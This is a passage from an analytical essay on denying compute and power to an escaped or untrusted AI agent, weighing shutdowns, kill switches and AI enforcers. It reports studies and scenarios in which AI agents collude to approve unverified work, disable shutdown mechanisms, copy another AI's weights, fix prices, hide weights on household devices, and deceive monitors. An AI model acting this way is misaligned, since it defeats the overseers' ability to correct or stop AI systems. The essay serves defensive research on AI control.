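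Vermeer considers AI tools more promising than an internet shutdown or electromagnetic pulses, but highly speculative. He suggests using AI tools to attack the agent first, then shutting down the internet to limit its spread, and using electromagnetic pulses only if everything else fails. The order matters because the AI tools also need power and may need the network to reach the agent.

Vermeer concludes that existing tools may not offer an effective solution. This is persuasive for an unprepared country acting alone, but he didn't assess what many governments could do together with a rehearsed plan.

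### What a national shutdown costs

Iran has shown that a government can disconnect a large country from the global internet for months. Its shutdown lasted from 28 February 2026, the day the war with the United States and Israel began, until 26 May. RFE/RL's *Internet Shutdown Adds To The Costs Of War For Iranians* reports that cross-border traffic was below 1% of its earlier average for nearly all of the first 52 days.

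An official of Iran's Chamber of Commerce put direct losses at $30 million to $40 million a day and indirect damage at $70 million to $80 million. The monitoring group NetBlocks estimated a loss of about $1.8 billion over 48 days, according to Iran International's *Iran internet blackout at 48 days, NetBlocks cites $1.8 billion economic hit* (2026). That is about $38 million a day, which is within the official's range for direct losses. The war was also damaging the economy, so all these estimates are uncertain.

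Iran's authorities tried to limit the damage by keeping selected institutions and businesses online. A spokesman for the country's guilds objected that this was useless to online shops whose customers were still offline. In a cutoff aimed at an AI agent, every exemption would also give the agent a possible way through. Defenders would have to exempt some of their own systems, which would be the agent's main targets.

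The shutdown also depended on equipment that the state controlled. In September, Iran's deputy communications minister said that if Starlink satellite internet spread widely, the government would no longer be able to cut the internet in a crisis and would have to cut the country's electricity instead (*Iran Digital Pulse, September 2026*, Digital Impact Lab, 2026). Defenders facing an AI agent could likewise have to use measures that harm more people if they can't switch off the networks it uses.

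### When a cut-off helps the agent

An indiscriminate cut-off can leave an agent stronger relative to the defenders. Suppose the agent has 1% as much effective compute as the defenders, and a power cut disables 90% of their compute but only half of the agent's, because some of its copies run on solar panels. The agent's compute now equals 5% of the defenders'. If it needed 10% to win, the power cut has closed almost half the gap.

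Any copies of the agent that survived the cut-off could multiply again once service returned. Ross Gruetzemacher therefore argues in *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* that defenders must neutralise the agent before they reconnect anything. He describes how the agent might prepare for a cut-off by hiding pieces of its weights on household devices, along with a program that would follow the news and restart the agent when reports suggested that restrictions were ending.

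Gruetzemacher proposes that leaders order a cut-off only when the harm from the agent is roughly as large as the damage the cut-off itself would do. His mildest measures affect at most one data centre, while the most severe shut down power and could endanger billions of people by disrupting food, water and medical care. The rule is sensible, but leaders also have to consider the chance that the cut-off will fail. If it has only a 20% chance of working, it is worth ordering only if success would prevent at least five times as much harm as the cut-off causes.

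This threshold rises as more of the economy runs on AI. Once hospitals, banks and food distributors can't work without data centres, switching them off does more damage, so an agent can cause more harm before a cut-off becomes the less harmful option. A patient agent could keep the harm it causes below the threshold while it spread.

### Cutting off only the right machines

A selective cut-off avoids much of this damage, and it can be quick when the owner knows which machines to isolate. In July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute noticed unusual data transfers during a test in which some agents had taken unauthorised actions on the internet. It ended the runs and isolated the machines within an hour, according to Eurasia Review's *How We Will Know We Have Lost Control Of AI*. But the institute had set up the test, and its agents had not escaped onto other people's computers.

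OpenAI has since changed its procedure. Axios reports that staff must now pause any activity that monitoring flags as dangerous, unless they identify a false alarm within 30 minutes. Making a pause the default should help when nobody is sure what is happening. It might not have prevented the misjudgement in June, because staff thought they had an innocent explanation for the alert.

Disconnecting only the affected systems also depends on detection, which is still unreliable. In Anthropic's tests, its monitoring missed 20 of 40 simulated attacks in all ten trials and caught only eight in every trial. If defenders find one compromised data centre but can't tell which others are affected, they may have to choose between leaving the agent running and disconnecting a whole network.

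An up-to-date register of chips, robots and their owners would give responders more choices by letting them isolate one type of machine or one company's sites. They would also need working ways to shut machines off, such as chip licences that a regulator could stop renewing or the disconnection equipment that Texas requires for new large power users. Owners would need to know in advance whose orders to obey, and how to check that an order was genuine if the agent could forge messages.

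None of this can be set up in the week between the two turns of RAND's exercise. Unregistered chips and robots would also keep running, as would open-weight models on private computers. A selective cut-off is therefore most useful early, while most copies are still in places defenders know about.

Some automatic disconnection switches could be ready before anyone suspects a particular agent. Gruetzemacher compares them to the circuit breakers that halt stock trading during a crash, and recommends that they disconnect by default if somebody tampers with them. That would stop an agent from disabling the switches to stay online, but it would also let an agent cause a blackout by tampering with them. Hospitals, water systems and food suppliers would need to be able to keep working during a disconnection. Preparing them for this would also make leaders more willing to order one, and give an agent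 more reason to believe that they would.

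## Who enforces denial when AI systems run the economy

Today, resource denial depends mostly on people. Officials withhold export licences, utilities disconnect customers, and salespeople turn down suspicious orders. If AI systems take over these jobs, they will have to refuse chips, electricity and contracts to untrusted agents, and somebody will have to verify that they do. Outsiders would find this difficult because they could learn of wrongful refusals from customers' complaints, but an untrusted agent that was served would not report it.

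### The regress of trust

If defenders have another AI check the enforcer, they also need to know whether the checker is honest, and adding more AI checkers repeats the problem. The chain of checks has to end with something that people can check for themselves or have separate grounds to trust.

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith divides possible overseers into trusted ones, which people can assume aren't scheming against them, and untrusted ones. People and weak AI systems such as GPT-4 are trusted, while another copy of the supervised agent is not. But trusted overseers may not recognise a superintelligent agent's strategies, and an overseer capable enough to recognise them may side with the agent. Carlsmith thinks it might be possible to build a strong overseer out of many weaker trusted systems, but calls it "extremely dicey" to rely on untrusted ones against a superintelligence.

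Enforcers can also fail without conspiring. Suppose three AI systems review every chip sale, and each misses 10% of forbidden sales. If their mistakes are independent, only 0.1% of forbidden sales get past all three, but if they run the same model and all miss the same sales, 10% get through.

Even an enforcer that works perfectly might serve only its owner's interests. A cloud company's AI could deny compute to every other firm's untrusted agents but exempt the company's own.

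The agent may outwit the enforcer. In AI 2027, a fictional scenario by the AI Futures Project, a company uses three older models to monitor its newest one, Agent-5. Two of them are obsolete, and the third is colluding with Agent-5. Agent-5 also designed much of the monitoring system.

Enforcers may not have the resources to check every action, so they may only check a sample. If they check one action in ten at random and a theft takes three actions, there is a 73% chance that they check none of the three. Carlsmith expects this problem to shrink if defenders have trusted AI and plenty of compute to run it on, which is another reason for them to keep a lead in compute.

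### Agents that approve each other's unchecked work

Shi and colleagues (2026) studied pairs of AI agents that check each other's work over a long series of tasks. Each agent looks for a bug in a computer program, then decides whether to accept the other's finding. Under the rules, it may accept only if it has the complete record of the other's work. These records run from 2,000 to 24,000 characters, but the agents can send each other only two messages of 200 characters, so they should always reject. However, they earn points when their verdict matches whether the work was correct, and because it usually is, accepting earns more points than rejecting.

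*PROVE* (2026) reports that agents started accepting each other's work without the required record in 93.6% of runs across ten models. Of 100 agents that used Alibaba's Qwen3.6, 98 had written themselves a note relaxing the rule before they first broke it.

"Collusion" is a strong word for this, since human colleagues might also ignore a rule they couldn't follow. But an AI that sells compute could easily be in a similar position, with a customer record too long to read and a reward for completed sales.

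*Sticky Collusion* (Cahyono, 2026) tested how to stop this behaviour once it has begun. Cahyono saved the histories of 45 pairs of agents that had started colluding, then resumed each one under different conditions. The table shows how often both agents accepted unverified work.

| Change | GPT-6-Luna | DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (reward continues) | 83% | 100% | 100% |
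| Reward stops, and a notice tells the agents | 56% | 100% | 97% |
| Unexplained penalty for each violation | 66% | 100% | 98% |
| Penalty plus an audit message naming the violation | 19% | 82% | 86% |
| Reward stops, and both agents lose their memory | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Replacing one agent helped only when there was no reward. In that case, the new agent never accepted unverified work, although its partner still did in 56% to 99% of verdicts, depending on the model. When the reward continued, the new agent learned to accept unverified work too. Even when the two agents ran different models, they were colluding again within five rounds in 69 of 90 runs.

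The best remedy was to make the rule possible to follow. When Cahyono let the agents send complete records and planted faulty work, the colluding agents accepted it in only 2 of 135 cases. This is encouraging for defenders who design the rules well. But unlike an enforcer that shared an untrusted agent's goals, these agents had no reason to want faulty work to pass.

Wiping memory also worked, but *PROVE* objects that memory is what makes long-running agents useful. It proposes training agents to insist on evidence instead.

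### Agents that protect each other from shutdown

Cutting off an agent's compute shuts it down, and some models resist doing this to another AI. In *Peer-Preservation in Frontier Models*, Potter and colleagues (2026) gave eight models a routine job at a fictional company, such as grading another AI's work or managing the server that held its weights. Doing the job properly would lead to the other AI's shutdown. Nobody asked the models to prevent this, but all eight sometimes did.

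*AI models will secretly scheme to protect other AI models* (Kahn, 2026) reports that Gemini 3 Flash disabled the shutdown mechanism in 99.7% of trials when it had a history of working well with the other AI. Gemini 3 Pro copied the other AI's weights to a different server in up to 97% of trials. Such copying is the worst outcome for resource denial, because the enforcer would be helping the agent escape. Claude Haiku 4.5 tended to refuse the job openly, so the operator would at least know to find another enforcer.

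Google DeepMind found that models rarely schemed to save themselves unless their prompts stressed the importance of their goal. Dawn Song, who led the research on models protecting other AIs, told Kahn that her team's prompts contained no such language. She doesn't know why the models behaved as they did.

A replication, *Peer Preservation in LLMs*, found the same general pattern in five of the models, although its figures for Gemini 3 Flash differed from the original by more than 20 percentage points. It also replaced the AI facing shutdown with a human employee facing dismissal, and found no significant difference. The models therefore don't seem to be especially loyal to other AIs. They gave more protection to colleagues, human or AI, with whom they had worked well, so defenders should probably rotate enforcers so that they don't build up a history with the agents they supervise. Rotation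 wouldn't remove the problem entirely, since models gave some protection even to uncooperative colleagues.

Agents don't always go along with one another. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), one agent hesitated to run unauthorised code during the Hugging Face breach but ran it after another posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline, while others refused to take part.

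### Whether a mixture of systems is safer

In *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion*, Keppo, Li and colleagues (2026) had AI agents built on the DeepSeek-R1 model set prices as competing sellers. Two identical agents with long-term goals settled on prices 22% above the competitive level. The gap fell to 10% when one agent cared only about immediate profit, and to 7% when one had less access to its rival's past prices. It was only 2% to 8% when one seller used a simpler learning algorithm instead of a language model.

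Three sellers raised prices by 36%, more than two did, but five raised them by only 3%. Pairing a large model with a smaller one barely helped, because the smaller one followed the larger one's lead. A company that uses a small version of its model to check the large version may therefore get less protection than it thinks.

These results seem to conflict with Cahyono's finding that pairs of different models soon colluded again. But his pairs were all language models that earned the same reward for accepting. Enforcers bought from several companies may not be varied enough if they all have similar training and the same incentives.

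*Evaluating LLM Agent Collusion in Double Auctions* (2025) reports that AI sellers in simulated auctions colluded more when they could message each other. Oversight reduced collusion, but sellers under urgent pressure could keep colluding even when they knew a regulator was watching.

Suppliers can charge high prices without serving forbidden customers or colluding. *Is Anyone Enforcing the Cartel?* (2026) points out that a cartel exists only if its members would punish one that cut its prices, and prices alone don't show whether they would. Similarly, two enforcers that never report each other might be colluding, or might have nothing to report. Defenders could test this by planting violations and seeing who reports them. Carlsmith suggests a similar test for AI overseers, although a superintelligent overseer might recognise the planted cases.

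### What companies already delegate

AI systems already do some of the enforcement. At OpenAI, AI monitors read other models' reasoning and raise the alerts that start the 30-minute countdown to a pause. OpenAI's end goal is "fully autonomous shutdown procedures for severe issues". OpenAI says its current monitoring would have alerted staff more than a day before its agents breached Hugging Face, but it tested this after it knew what the attack looked like.

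Salesforce's subsidiary MuleSoft sells Agent Kill Switch, which blocks a misbehaving agent at the gateways that connect a company's agents to AI models. Axios reports that an operator can stop a single request, session or agent, or, in an emergency, an entire company account. An AI tool can flag suspicious agents, but MuleSoft's *Detect and Contain Rogue Agents* explains that a person has to review each case before the system quarantines anything. Okta's kill switch for AI agents is also manual.

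MuleSoft argues that people hesitate to stop an agent when the evidence is ambiguous, so a stop should be easy to reverse. Easy reversal lowers the cost of a mistaken stop, which justifies stopping agents on weaker evidence. If wrongly stopping an agent costs $100 and leaving a rogue one running costs $10,000, an operator should stop any agent with more than about a 1% chance of being rogue.

The switch works only on agents that have a registered identity and use the company's gateways. An escaped agent that runs its own weights on its own chips needs neither, so it can avoid the switch.

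For now, AI systems raise the alarm and people usually decide what to cut off. That will be hard to maintain if agents can do serious damage in less than 30 minutes. But if shutdown is automatic, an untrusted agent could get the defenders' AI systems shut down by making them look dangerous.

### One purchase of compute

Several proposed safeguards for AI-run markets would work together in an ordinary purchase. Suppose a delivery company's agent wants to rent 80 H100s for a day at $2.50 per chip per hour, for a total of $4,800.

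The seller's AI would first check the agent's digital identity, which names both the agent and the person or firm it acts for. The certificates that Arbel and colleagues propose for AI-run firms would work for this. If the agent delegates the purchase to another agent, it has to pass this identity on, as agents do in MuleSoft's system.

The purchase then passes the spending limit, because the delivery company allows its agent $5,000 a day. The limit also caps compute, since $5,000 a day at this price rents about 83 chips, enough for two copies of a frontier model. As with the export rule's limit on rented compute, the agent could get around this cap by using many sellers, unless they all check a shared record.

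That record could be a ledger of who rented which chips, for how long and for what job. Inspectors could check its entries as they would under MIRI's treaty, partly by rerunning some of the declared jobs. If inspectors reran 1% of jobs and always recognised a false declaration, an agent that lied about 500 jobs would have a 99% chance of getting caught, but one that lied about ten would have only a 10% chance.

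If the delivery company's chips turned out to be running an untrusted agent, the company would be liable for any harm. This would give owners a reason to keep their agents' spending limits low and watch what the agents buy. But a victim who sues for negligence in a US court normally has to show that the harm was foreseeable, which is difficult when an agent does something nobody expected. And a company worth $1 million can't pay for $1 billion of damage. Compulsory insurance would help, because insurers would have reasons to inspect the agents they covered.

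An untrusted agent could still get through by stealing the delivery company's identity or by working for an owner who didn't know what it was. The seller's AI might also accept a short summary of the job instead of the full record, as the agents did in Shi and colleagues' experiment. A tamper-evident ledger would reveal later changes to an entry but wouldn't stop anyone from making a false one. Any seller outside the system could also charge extra for skipping the checks.

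### Who holds the last key

Someone or something must be able to overrule the AI systems, however many of them share the routine work. There are four main candidates, and each requires defenders to trust something different.

People with physical controls can enforce denial without trusting any AI, for example by opening a circuit breaker or closing a gas valve. Even in the AI 2027 scenario, Agent-5 puts off an open coup because people could still "pull the plug". But people also have to know when to cut the supply, and Agent-5 makes sure its overseers never see evidence that would make them want to.

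*Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), by Kulveit and colleagues, argues that ordinary incentives could slowly erode human influence over the economy, the state and other important systems, even without a sudden advance in AI or an openly hostile system. A government that gets most of its revenue from AI-run firms, for example, has less need to listen to its citizens.

A cap could erode in the same way. Suppose regulators limit an agent to 1% of the defenders' compute, then raise its share by about 26% a year because it does useful work. After ten years it has 10%, the share at which it could win in the earlier example. Nobody has broken a rule or bypassed a control, and there was never an obvious time to intervene.

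*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of such scenarios, points out that they assume uninterrupted progress in AI. People who are losing influence might interrupt it while they still can. But they would resist a step only if it seemed bad enough, and a small increase in a useful agent's share probably wouldn't seem so.

**Rival AI systems.** If several powerful AI systems have different goals, each may gain by exposing others that break their limits. Defenders would then have superhuman inspectors without having to trust any one of them completely. This situation resembles the strategy-stealing argument, since no single system would have a large advantage.

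The main danger is that rival AI systems make a deal. AI Futures Project's *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?* (2026) describes a scenario in which the US government orders two AI systems to test each other. One correctly concludes that the other, Agent-4, is working against people. But Agent-4 has already altered its records and casts suspicion on its accuser, so human experts can't be certain which to believe. The president shuts Agent-4 down, but by then a stolen copy has allied with a Chinese AI. The scenario is fiction, not evidence that this would happen, but it illustrates a real difficulty, since people would have to judge a dispute between AI systems far more capable than themselves.

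**A jointly built treaty enforcer.** Rival states could design a new AI whose goal is to enforce an agreement between them, then replace their existing systems with it. AI 2027 describes how they might do this without trusting each other, by replacing the systems in stages while each state monitored the other. A state that broke the agreement when the work was 30% complete would have to fight both its rival and the 30% of its own infrastructure that already ran the enforcer. Once the replacement was nearly complete, each state's own systems would help find any data centres it had hidden.

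Such an enforcer could also cap AIs' resources directly. A reader commenting on *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?* imagines it limiting one AI to 25% of the resources in space and another to 50%.

*Coercive Cooperation*, an essay on strategy between great powers, suggests why states might agree to something like this. It assigns each side a value of 95 for cooperation, 100 for winning dominance, and −100 for losing. With these numbers, a state should gamble on dominance only if its chance of winning is above 97.5%. The figures are illustrative, and leaders who care strongly about victory might choose differently.

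The objection is that this works only if people already know how to give a superintelligent AI the goals they want. In the AI 2027 scenario, they don't, and the two states' AI systems secretly design the enforcer, Consensus-1, to serve themselves. Even an enforcer with the intended goals could make mistakes permanent. If the treaty set a cap badly, people might be unable to change it. Forethought's *The trajectory of the future could soon get set in stone* lists AI-enforced institutions among the developments that could have extremely persistent effects.

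**One dominant trusted system.** A single trusted AI with most of the world's compute could watch every market and match any untrusted agent. It would have no equals to conspire with, and defenders wouldn't have to get rival states to agree on anything. But if its goals were subtly wrong, no other system could stop it. Even if its goals were right, whoever gave it orders could rule everyone else.

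People with physical levers seem the best choice for now, because the other three arrangements depend on AI systems whose goals nobody can yet verify. But the levers will become less useful as AI improves. Carlsmith therefore wants people to use restrictions mainly on weaker AI systems and have those systems help develop reliable ways of giving AI safe goals. He thinks people probably need such methods before they build superintelligence. If so, resource denial can give people time to develop these methods but can't replace them.

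### The cost of holding back

Whoever has the final say over what resources the agents get will be under pressure to loosen the limits. Suppose two companies start out the same size. One grows 20% a year because it gives its agents all the compute they can use, while its more cautious rival grows 10%. After ten years, the first will be 2.4 times as large as the second and can outbid it for chips, staff and customers.

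States face the same problem on a larger scale. In an interview with Forethought, Damon Binder argues that competition makes slow growth hard to sustain, partly because physical output contributes to military power. If two countries' automated economies started at the same size, and one doubled every year while the other doubled every three years, the first would be 16 times as large as the second after six years.

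An agreement could remove much of this pressure, but each side would need to know that the other was complying. *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* (Choussat and Khoja, 2026) rejects the common argument that this requirement makes an international slowdown unworkable. In July 2026, more than a thousand employees of leading AI companies called on the US government to support work on the tools needed to pace AI development, and OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed the call. Companies may find it easier to support restraint that also binds their competitors.

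Resource denial demands less than a general slowdown, because it restricts only untrusted agents. A company could still give trusted systems as much compute as it liked. It would give up the extra profit that an untrusted agent would earn over the best trusted one, so making trusted systems more capable would reduce the temptation to cheat. The company would also have a strong incentive to declare its most profitable agent trustworthy, which is a good reason for somebody else to decide which agents to trust.

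### What a capped agent has to lose

A strict cap may also give an agent more reason to rebel. Suppose an agent values total control at 100, a failed rebellion at zero, and life under its cap at *C*. It gains by rebelling if its chance of success is greater than *C*/100. If the cap is so strict that *C* is only 2, the agent will rebel at any chance above 2%, whereas it would wait for a chance above 20% if *C* were 20.

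This suggests rewarding agents that cooperate, and Carlsmith thinks people should look hard for ways to reward them. But rewarding them with compute can backfire. If the extra compute raises the value of cooperation from 2 to 20 and the chance of a successful rebellion from 1% to 30%, an agent that was better off cooperating is now better off rebelling.

Rewards are safer if they don't increase what the agent can do now. Kahn reports that Anthropic already tells Claude it will try to preserve the weights of models it no longer sells. Storing weights takes no AI chips, so it leaves a cap on compute intact. Anthropic doesn't limit the promise to models that cooperate, but Carlsmith points out that even unconditional benefits can help, because an agent that takes over the world wouldn't need them.

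How well a reward works also depends on what the agent wants. If the agent values every unit of resources equally, a guaranteed 1% of the world's resources is worth only 1% as much to it as total control. If its satisfaction grows with the square root of its resources, the same 1% is worth 10% as much as total control, and rebelling makes sense only if the chance of success is above 10%. Carlsmith expects rewards to work best on goals of this kind, which need few resources to satisfy.

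Defenders may not know what an untrusted agent wants. Carlsmith suggests offering it things that are useful for almost any goal, such as money or compute, but resource denial is meant to withhold these. Defenders could instead save a copy of the agent and reward it later, once better tools can reveal its goals. The agent would have to believe this promise, which it may doubt because researchers have already made false offers to AI systems in experiments. To make such promises more credible, Carlsmith proposes a channel that people never use to deceive an AI.

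Defenders also can't easily reward only the agents that cooperate, because a scheming agent may look cooperative. They could instead pay for evidence they can check, such as proof that an enforcer has been letting forbidden buyers through. This would make collusion riskier, since any member of a colluding group could collect the reward by exposing the others. But the group could offer its members a share of the gains from a takeover, and defenders might have to keep raising their own offer.

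All of this works best on agents that would be unlikely to succeed if they tried to take control. A superintelligent agent that could easily take control would have little reason to accept a small reward from people when it could take everything they had.
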